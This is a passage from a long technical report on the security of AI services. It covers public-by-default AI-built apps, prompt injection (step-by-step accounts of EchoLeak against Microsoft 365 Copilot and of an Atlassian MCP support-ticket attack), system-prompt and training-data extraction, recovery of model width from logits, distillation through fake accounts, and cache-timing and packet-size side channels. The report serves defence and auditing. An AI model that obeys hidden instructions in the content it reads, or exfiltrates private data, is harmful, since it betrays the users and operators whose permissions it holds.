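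McKinsey (2026) said that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. This is compatible with CodeWall's account if McKinsey doesn't count employees' searches as client data. The strength of the finding depends on what the logs recorded and how far back they go, since the flaw may have existed for two years. Asana found no sign that customers had viewed each other's records, and that finding also depends on what its logs covered.

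Operators need to replace any password or token that could have been accessed, even if nobody is known to have copied it. Customers will want to know what the logs show about their own data.

### When a public setting is a vulnerability

Sharing settings are access decisions too, although the person choosing one may be thinking only about how to send a colleague a link.

In August 2026 xAI (now SpaceXSI) gave all users of its Grok assistant a tool that builds an app from a description and publishes it at its own web address. xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) calls the tool Grok Build, which is also the name of the coding assistant that uploaded private repositories. In November the security company Claroc reported that it had tried 43,551 of these addresses and found 37,571 working apps, 35,578 of which opened without a login.

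Most of the exposed Grok-built apps were games, calculators and landing pages, which their creators presumably wanted people to see. According to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026), about one in ten contained internal or personal data, and Claroc rated the material in roughly 2% as high or critical in severity. Claroc found a hospital group's list of more than 3,500 employees and an intensive care briefing on a single patient. A contractor's timesheet app had employees' passwords in its code. Nobody knows whether anyone other than the researchers collected this material.

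An app stays private until its creator clicks Publish. In the paid account that Claroc used, the next screen offered "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you", with the first already selected. The addresses were hard to guess, since many consisted of four random words. But a visitor's computer looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and some companies keep searchable records of these lookups, so a stranger could find the app without being sent the link.

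According to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), SpaceXSI replied that apps are private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps and that its own employees' accounts start with "Only you". Popular AI (2026) notes in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* that a creator can complete every step without changing the preselected option. Yet 24 of the open apps came from staff at SpaceXSI and its sister company X. If the private default already applied to them, some employees must have changed it, so a better default wouldn't prevent every mistake.

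A public default suits a game. Public access is the user's choice only if the user understands who can get in and has the right to publish the data. "Anyone with the link" misleads the user if strangers can look up the link. Someone who builds a hospital app has no right to publish the patients' data, because the patients never saw the sharing screen. For apps that store personal or internal records, a public default can reasonably be called a vulnerability, even though the software worked as designed. Grok writes the app, so it could preselect "Only you" whenever it adds a database. Claroc found that ChatGPT's app builder preselects "Only me" for every app.

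Muse, another AI service, disabled sharing in October 2026 after a researcher showed that DNS records revealed the addresses of some shared pages. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 public assets made with four other building tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land, citing WIRED's account of the same research, describes 5,000 apps with virtually no security, of which nearly 2,000 seemed to expose private data. By either account, about 1% or less of the 380,000 assets had sensitive data, so the total is a poor measure of the harm.

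Choosing a stricter setting doesn't help if the app's own checks are wrong. Claroc asked Grok for a customer list for a four-person sales team, and Grok added a Google login without being asked. At login, the code added every user to the team before checking whether they were members, so the check always passed. An uninvited account could read every customer record, and it edited one and deleted another. The owner would have seen a working login page and had little reason to suspect a problem.

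### Prompt injection through a valid login

In prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in content that a model reads. Some people argue that this makes authentication a secondary concern, since an attacker who can steer a logged-in user's assistant doesn't need a login.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, supports part of this argument. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and company documents. The attack worked as follows:

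1. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot, worded as though they were for a human reader so that Microsoft's filter doesn't recognise them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential text from that material into the web address of an image in its reply.
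4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The request passes through a Microsoft service that the page trusts and delivers the text to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Every login was valid, and Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers.

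*Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (Willison, 2025) summarises a similar attack, which researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated on an MCP server from Atlassian, a maker of software for support teams. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee asks an assistant to handle it. The assistant follows the instructions using the employee's permissions and copies internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

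Stronger logins wouldn't have stopped either attack, but authentication still matters because the assistant's permissions determine how much an injected instruction can steal, and a server can't apply a user's permissions without knowing who the user is. EchoLeak could reach only what one employee could read. If Copilot had searched the whole company's files with a single powerful account, an email to the most junior employee could have exposed the chief executive's correspondence. At McHire, Moltbook and Lilli, an attacker didn't need prompt injection. Carroll and Curry tried it on Olivia, without success, before they found the login page.

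Narrower permissions can reduce the loss further. An assistant that handles support tickets may need to read only the records of the customer who opened the ticket. If an employee has to send the replies it drafts, they may notice another company's data before it goes out. Blocking images from outside addresses can stop data from leaving through image requests, though the EchoLeak attack got around such a block by using a trusted service. The records the assistant needs for its task are still at risk.

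## What a model's replies reveal

An account holder can learn things that the operator or the model's developer meant to keep private just by asking questions. This information comes from the text the model receives with the question, the model's weights, and the software around the model. Correct permissions on the claims database don't protect most of it.

| What a reply can disclose | Example at the insurer | Main protection |
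|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The rule for passing a claim to a human | Put nothing secret in it |
| Tool descriptions | The name and inputs of the claims lookup | Check permissions on every call |
| Other text in the model's input | An adjuster's private note in the claim file | Send the model only what the user may read |
| Memorised training data | An old letter that the insurer used to train its model | Leave private data out of the training |
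| Properties of the model | Its approximate size | Return fewer output scores |
| Error messages | A table name and the failed database query | Keep the details in a log |

### Why system prompts leak

To keep a system prompt private, an operator usually adds a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. The model receives that sentence in the same input as the user's question, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Developers train models to put the operator's instructions first, but the training covers only some ways of asking, so a model may still comply with an unusually phrased request. Developers also train models to be helpful, which makes them more inclined to reveal the prompt. Even an assistant that follows the instruction gives away part of its prompt when a user asks what it can help with.

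In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent question 41 commercial models in January 2026, with up to 20 attempts at each. The agent used ordinary chat access and adjusted its approach based on what had worked. The researchers count all 41 as successes. A single request was enough for 33 models, and the other eight responded only after the agent spread its request over several messages.

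Success in this study means that repeated attempts produced similar descriptions, with a consistency score of at least 0.7. Only Grok gave actual prompt text. Another 29% of the models described specific rules in detail, and 68% gave little more than a name and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. A model could describe itself this consistently without having a hidden prompt. Some of the 41 models may have had none, because companies that call a model through an API normally supply their own prompt. Eleven models named the wrong developer, which a real system prompt would probably have got right.

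The stronger evidence comes from prompts that the researchers could check. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the agent's version scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, disclosed 6,973 tokens of its own instructions when the researchers simply asked. (A token in this sense is a word or part of a word, and has nothing to do with access tokens.)

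Zheng and colleagues also put known prompts into four leading models and tested two kinds of protection:

| Protection in the system prompt | Average similarity of the extracted text | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | – |
| A "do not reveal" instruction | 0.676 | 6.0% |
| A list of known attacks and how to respond | 0.587 | 18.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the simple instruction than with no instruction, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The longer instruction described the same kinds of attack that the agent used, so it may work less well against other kinds. The similarity scores don't show what share of a prompt leaked, since the prompts of two similar assistants would probably score well above zero even without a leak.

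An operator can also run a filter outside the model that blocks any reply containing the prompt's exact words. But most of what the agent obtained was paraphrase, which is much harder to match.

### Writing a prompt that can leak

A system prompt should contain no keys, passwords or customer data, and no rule that stops working once users know it. Suppose the insurer's prompt includes a rule to approve windscreen claims under £300 without an inspection. A policyholder who learns this can claim £299 and avoid an inspection. If the insurer moves the limit into the claims system, the model can't repeat it. The claims system can also select some small claims for inspection at random, so that anyone who guesses the limit still risks an inspection.

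Some operators still have reason to keep their prompts secret. They may have spent months refining a prompt that a competitor could copy in minutes. A prompt can also show an attacker where the model makes exceptions. If the prompt permits detailed answers on a dangerous subject in an educational context, the attacker can pretend to be a teacher. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat prompt extraction as the first stage of a larger attack, but they conclude that current technology can't keep prompts secret.

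These are good reasons to slow extraction with filters and better instructions, but an operator should still assume that a patient user will get the substance of the prompt.

### Tools, records and error messages

The model's input includes a description of each tool, so a user can often get the model to list its tools. The list helps an attacker decide what to try, but it does little harm if the tool server checks the user's permissions on every call.

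Permissions may also have to differ within a single record. A policyholder may be allowed to see their claim but not the adjuster's note saying the garage's invoice looks inflated, so the tool server should remove the note before the record reaches the model.

Some interfaces also return output scores, the numbers used to rank possible next tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes classifiers that used such scores to predict details of the input that the question hadn't asked about. They did better than chance with as few as 100 data points and only the top 20 scores. Beating chance is a weak result, but it means that a private detail can affect the scores even when it doesn't appear in the reply.

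Error messages leak internal details when software passes them along unchanged. If the claims lookup fails, the database may return the failed query, a table name or the location of a file. The application server adds this to the model's input, and the model explains it to the policyholder. Developers may include this detail because the model can use it to correct its next call. A short error code often works just as well, and the server can keep the full message in a log for staff.

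### Memorised training data

A model memorises a passage when training encodes it in the weights so strongly that the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50.

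Extraction can produce much longer passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim text of books from four commercial models. The researchers started each attempt with the opening words of a book and usually got at least part of the first chapter before the model drifted from the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the books without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards). Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most text, but the researchers don't conclude that it memorised more than the others, because they ran most experiments only once per book.

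Anyone who can use a model can try to extract its training data. A database can restrict each row to its owner, but a model has no such control over what it learned in training, so login checks don't keep that data from users who are logged in. If an insurer trained its assistant on old claim letters, any policyholder who can use the assistant might be able to extract one.

A single letter is probably at much lower risk than a famous book, because models memorise text more easily when it appears many times in the training data. The insurer can avoid the risk by training only on material that every user may read and leaving private records to the claims lookup.

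### How output scores reveal a model's width

In 2024, two groups independently discovered that output scores can reveal part of a model's design. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the attack and defences against it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives more attention to how customers could use the same method to check on providers.

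Most of a language model's layers work together to turn the input into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector h. The number d is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to produce a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary:

`z = W h`

W has one row for each token and d columns. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width. Early Llama models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

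`p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_V))`

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Now suppose an attacker collects the scores for many prompts and puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. If the hidden vectors form the columns of a matrix H, then:

`Q = W H`, so `rank(Q) ≤ d`

The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after removing any that can be made by scaling and adding the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Q can't exceed d, however many prompts the attacker sends. It reaches d if the prompts are varied enough and W has rank d, which is nearly always true in practice.

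The following toy model has six tokens and a hidden width of two. The attacker sees only the scores in the last three columns.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paid | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| pending | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| refused | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| claim | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| garage | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |
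| glass | (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For instance, the score for "claim" under prompt A is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Every number in column C is twice the number in column B minus the number in column A. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of columns A and B, with different multipliers. The rank is two, so the attacker knows the hidden width is two.

The attacker has also nearly recovered W. Columns A and B together form the matrix WG, where G is a 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker can't find G from the scores, because a model with the matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same scores.

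Finlayson and colleagues point out that once the attacker has columns A and B, two scores from a new prompt are enough to calculate the other four. If "paid" scores 5 and "pending" scores 0, the only multipliers that fit are −1 for A and 2 for B, and these give the rest of column C.

Computers round their numbers, so in a real model no column is an exact mixture of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the matrix. The contributions drop sharply after the first d, where d is the model's width. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at almost exactly 2,048.

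### What the 2024 attack recovered

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also let callers set a logit bias, a number added to the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside R, the token that was already likeliest. A token's log probability differs from its score by an amount that is the same for every token in that reply, so subtracting one from another cancels it:

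`z_i − z_R = (log p_i − log p_R) − B`

The p values are the probabilities after the bias is applied. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives each token's score relative to R, and these differences have the same rank limit.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the last layer, up to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
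| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of 4,096 for a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurements suggested a width of 4,600 to 4,650, but they settled on the lower figure because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would have raised the measurement.

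The attack recovered one layer and gave no obvious way to reach the others. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. The attack mattered because nobody had previously extracted precise information about a commercial language model's weights through its public interface.

### Changes to the interfaces and later attacks

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and returned a log probability only for the token the model produced. The 2024 method doesn't work on such an interface, but it could still matter to a company that serves a privately trained model through software with the older options.

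Ellis and colleagues developed a more expensive method, NightVision, for these restricted interfaces. It sends strange prompts, such as mixtures of emoji and unrelated alphabets, for which the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Repeating each prompt many times therefore returns many different tokens, each with its log probability. The method keeps the tokens that appeared under a large set of the prompts and analyses the smaller matrix of their log probabilities. It also uses response times to estimate the model's number of layers.

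On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of hidden width were wrong by 23% on average. Four were exact and 12 were within 10%. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, so the method's accuracy on the biggest commercial models is unknown. NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, between 12 and 190 times the cost of the 2024 attack. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is about $400,000. The restrictions haven't made the measurement impossible, but few attackers would pay that much for a rough estimate of a model's hidden width.

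Removing probabilities while keeping logit bias is less effective. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered scores using only the token the model chose. Computers store large numbers less finely than small ones, and the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Adding a bias can therefore round a score differently depending on the score's absolute size, which sometimes changes the chosen token. An attacker who knows the range a score can fall in can recover the exact scores of a pair of tokens with at most 52 queries. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong recovered the whole last layer of a small model, again up to an unknown matrix. They also found a condition under which providers can hide the absolute size by subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the bias.

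Plain text also gives clues to a model's size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a minimum size from how well a model continues well-known texts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses obscure factual questions, on the reasoning that a model needs more parameters to store more facts. A provider can't block these methods by hiding scores, because they need only the answers that customers pay for.

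### Distillation by fraudulent accounts

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also collect a model's replies through an API and train its own model on them, reproducing some of the original's abilities without obtaining its weights.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's replies to train their own models. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The prompts concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which could be used as training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's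 campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from proxy services that ran many accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

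Per-account usage limits do little against an operation spread across thousands of fake accounts. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary customer might send.

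Rate limits still help, because they force the attacker to open more accounts, and account verification makes each new account harder to get. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that attackers had used most. It also looks for groups of accounts that share payment methods, are active at the same hours or send thousands of variations on one prompt. But according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), later campaigns also used API keys stolen from customers who had already passed verification.

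Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, some of which matched named staff, but outsiders can't examine most of this evidence. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, since distillation itself is a normal technique.

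In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies. Their support adds weight, but some dates don't fit. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later in 2025. It also doesn't settle how much the companies' models owe to distillation and how much to their own research.

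Some access is open and legal. According to 蕃新聞, the Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI and Google sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Identity checks can't keep out a customer the provider has knowingly accepted, so the provider has to rely on its contract and on monitoring how the customer uses the model.

### What users and auditors lose

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and providers increasingly hide this reasoning. Distillers value it because it shows another model how to reach an answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who obtained hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Hidden reasoning can therefore leak through replies much as a system prompt can.

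Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes this drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller if some distillers have evaded detection.

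Defenses against extraction also harm some legitimate customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts false alarms at under 0.1%, but adds that Anthropic may charge for a request it has wrongly blocked. If that rate applies to every request, a business that sends a million a month could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked. The US agencies' advice to alter replies subtly for suspected distillers could do more harm, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

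Hiding the reasoning also makes answers harder to check. If the insurer's assistant says a policy doesn't cover a windscreen, staff may want to know whether it relied on the right clause or misread the date. The assistant can write an explanation afterwards, but staff can't compare it with the reasoning that led to the answer.

Developers use logit bias to keep a model from producing certain words or to restrict it to a fixed set of answers. Auditors can use full output scores to detect changes that a provider hasn't announced. Finlayson and colleagues explain that if the scores for a fixed prompt change but still fit the same low-dimensional pattern, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the pattern also changes, the last layer is different.

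Tests that use only text can catch some substitutions. Li cites an audit in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that didn't match the original weights. But in other research Li cites, text-only tests were about as accurate as random guessing at detecting quantization, a form of compression that a host might use to save money. A customer without scores could therefore pay for the full model and receive a compressed one.

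The case for hiding reasoning is stronger than the case for hiding all scores. Distillers have targeted reasoning on a large scale, while the 2024 attack obtained one layer of little practical use. Finlayson and colleagues argued at the time that the benefits of keeping scores available outweighed the harm, though they acknowledged that full lists of scores can also help distil a model.

Providers can restrict an interface without closing it completely. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop their attack but preserve one of the main uses of logit bias. They also suggested allowing logit bias or log probabilities in a request but not both, since their attack was ten times cheaper when it could use the two together. A provider could also give detailed scores and reasoning only to auditors whose identity it has checked and whose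 contract forbids training models on that data.

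## What timing and encrypted traffic reveal

An interface can leak information even if the text of every reply is harmless. An account holder may be able to infer from the delay before a reply starts that somebody else has sent the same text. An observer may be able to infer what a conversation is about from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

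### Why repeated text gets a faster reply

Before a model writes its first word, it must process the whole prompt. The results for each token depend only on that token and the text before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the inference server can therefore process those tokens once, keep the results in memory and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. A request that reuses stored results is a cache hit, and one that can't is a miss. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) found that on a model with 7 billion parameters, the first token after a hit arrived in 22% of the usual time.

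Caching is useful to an insurer whose claims assistant starts every prompt with the same system prompt. But if all policyholders share one cache, response times can reveal what others have submitted. Someone with a copy of a solicitor's letter could paste it into the chat, and if the reply started unusually quickly, that would suggest another policyholder had recently pasted the same letter.

The attacker needs the letter's exact opening, because cached text is reused only up to the first token that differs. A cache hit doesn't identify the sender, and providers typically keep cached text for only five minutes to 24 hours.

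### One delay and many

The following times are invented. An auditor owns two accounts, A and B, at the same provider. In ten trials, account A sends a new random text and account B then sends the same text. In ten other trials, account B sends a random text that nobody has sent before. The auditor records how long account B waits for the first token.

| Text sent by account B | Delay in milliseconds, sorted |
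|---|---|
| Already sent by account A | 142, 155, 160, 171, 178, 190, 204, 221, 260, 315 |
| New | 185, 212, 230, 241, 248, 256, 270, 288, 310, 340 |

A single delay proves little, because network traffic and the server's workload also affect it. Counting any delay up to 204 milliseconds as a cache hit would catch seven of the ten repeated texts and wrongly flag one of the ten new ones. If an attacker tried 1,000 texts, of which only ten were in the cache, about seven of those ten would get a fast reply, but so would about 99 of the other 990. Only about 7% of the fast replies would be real hits.

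The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares all the delays at once. For every time t, it takes the share of repeated texts answered by then and subtracts the share of new ones. The result is the largest difference:

`D = max over t of [F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)]`

Here D is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, at 204 milliseconds. If the provider didn't share its cache between the accounts, a gap this large would appear by chance about 2.6% of the time. With 250 delays of each kind, the probability of the same gap would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴², too low for chance to be a plausible explanation.

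The auditor can collect 250 delays because each trial uses a new text. An attacker interested in one particular letter can't do this, because the first attempt puts the letter in the cache and makes later attempts fast even if it wasn't there before.

### The audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their prompts were 5,000 random letters long, so two would almost never match by accident. They measured 250 delays of each kind and reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸. They tested for caching first within one account, then between two accounts in the same organisation, and finally between two unconnected accounts.

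Tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI shared the cache for GPT-4o mini only within an organisation, as its documentation said, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Haiku.

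A real test can need many requests. In one series of 25 identical requests to the OpenAI search model, six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the rest took 76 to 280. The researchers suspect that OpenAI spread the requests over several servers with separate caches. A negative result doesn't rule out caching. The researchers found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek reports cache hits to its customers.

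Gu and colleagues also tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, but couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. They told the providers about the cache sharing in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), commercial APIs limited each cache to one organisation, workspace or account by November 2026.

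### Routers can undo the separation

When a router forwards many customers' requests through one of its own accounts, the model provider may give all those customers the same cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigated whether this happens at OpenRouter, a widely used router. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) later traced where the separation between customers fails.

Their test uses the number of input tokens read from the cache, which many APIs report, so it doesn't depend on timing. One customer sends a long random text, a second customer sends the same text, the first repeats it, and the second sends something new. Cached-token counts of 0, 1408, 1408 and 0 mean that the second customer's first request used what the first customer's request had cached.

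Of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, 12 had at least one route where this happened. One tested negative, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. On the route where the researchers compared credentials, sharing occurred in all five trials with OpenRouter's own provider account and in none of the five where each customer supplied a separate provider key.

On another production service, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words that a second test account had sent. Each word was one of four known possibilities, and the experiment took 258 requests. With 2,048 possibilities per word, the same method would need 98,370 requests. Recovering free-form text this way is therefore still impractical, but working out which of a few options someone chose on a known form is more plausible.

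### Why hiding a hit fails

A provider could delay the reply to each cache hit so that it takes as long as a miss. Customers would lose the faster reply, but the provider would still save computing time. Sun and Xiao found that this saving can still be detected, because requests waiting behind the hit start earlier. On an otherwise idle server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

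An attacker can test whether a server has cached a text by sending it in the middle of a burst of short requests and timing those requests rather than the one containing the text. On a server carrying recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, one burst was enough to tell almost perfectly whether a text of at least 256 tokens was cached, with one false alarm in 782 trials with uncached text.

This gets around the problem of having only one attempt per text, but rare targets remain difficult. If one candidate in 1,000 is cached, Sun and Xiao cautiously estimate that as few as 14% of positive results could be correct. They ran these tests on their own equipment. When they spread requests over four servers without regard to their caches, a single burst did little better than guessing.

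Random delays have to be long to work. Sun and Xiao measure an attack's advantage, the chance that it labels a cached text "cached" minus the chance that it labels an uncached text "cached". To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, they had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds.

Some systems instead try to reduce cache sharing. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that, according to Sun and Xiao, allows the first cache hit between customers and restricts later ones. Sun and Xiao could detect the first hit, and the restrictions gave them another signal.

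### What separate caches cost

The reliable fix is to mix a secret value for each customer, called a salt, into the cache's lookup, so that identical texts from two customers don't match. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request. Gu and colleagues expected this to reduce performance only slightly, reasoning that different users rarely send the same long opening.

AI agents have weakened that reasoning. A coding agent begins every request with the same instructions and tool descriptions, and Sun and colleagues found 1,559 to 8,794 reusable tokens in the public openings they examined. In their model of such traffic, input cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much with everything separated as with a fully shared cache. Sharing only the approved public opening added 1.7 to 2.5% to the cost of a fully shared cache. Addagada estimates from a simulation that a similar design keeps 93% of caching's benefit.

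The operator has to separate private text from shared text correctly, because any private text in the shared part is still detectable. A classifier can make this decision instead, but according to *Mirage* (2026), everyone who uses a text that the classifier marks as sensitive loses the benefit of sharing it.

OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic separates them by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A router with thousands of customers therefore can't easily give each one a separate cache at the provider. Sun and colleagues want providers to offer a customer label and enforce it themselves.

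### How packet sizes reveal words

The cache attacks require an account, but an observer on the network needs only to record encrypted packets, whose size depends on the length of the content:

`encrypted size = content size + C`

Encryption adds a small, constant number of bytes to each message, so a chatbot that sends each token as soon as it is ready reveals the token's length to anyone observing the traffic. If an insurer's assistant answers "Your claim has been paid" one word at a time, the observer can work out lengths of 4, 6, 4, 5 and 5, counting the space before each later word. "Your claim has been lost" produces the same lengths, so the observer has to guess which sentence is more likely.

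In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to guess a chatbot's replies from encrypted traffic. They trained it on the target chatbot's writing style and gave it earlier sentences as context. It accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of filler to each piece of a reply.

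Sending several tokens together also hides their individual lengths. The Whisper Leak attack by McDonald and Bar Or can still work, because it uses patterns in the whole sequence of packet sizes and the pauses between packets. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attack that recovers topics and approximates the text of replies from such sequences, though it works less well on users' prompts.

### Whisper Leak and false alarms

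McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out questions about the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to every model. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers on the recorded sizes and pauses, then tested them on unseen versions of the question.

The researchers scored the classifiers on precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of target conversations found. A combined score of 100% means a classifier ranks every target above every other conversation, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, according to the study's table, although its text gives the threshold as 98%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models.

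Nearly half the test conversations were about money laundering, the target topic, which would be rare on a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. At that ratio, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations raises about 100 false alarms for every target. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or report 100% precision while finding 5 to 20% of targets.

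That 100% comes from a small test. The published figures fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, where one false alarm is a rate of about four in 10,000. For a classifier that finds half the targets, a single false alarm would reduce the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%, which is the figure in the table for four of the models. The test was too small to show whether precision would stay high on a busy network, and McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. An observer could do better by watching one person over many conversations, since repeated alarms are less likely to be false.

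McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or didn't respond. On a Microsoft-hosted model, random filler lowered the combined score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but a better classifier could bring that risk back.

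### Agents leave more traffic

An agent contacts the model again after each tool call, so it leaves an observer a longer record than a single question and answer would.

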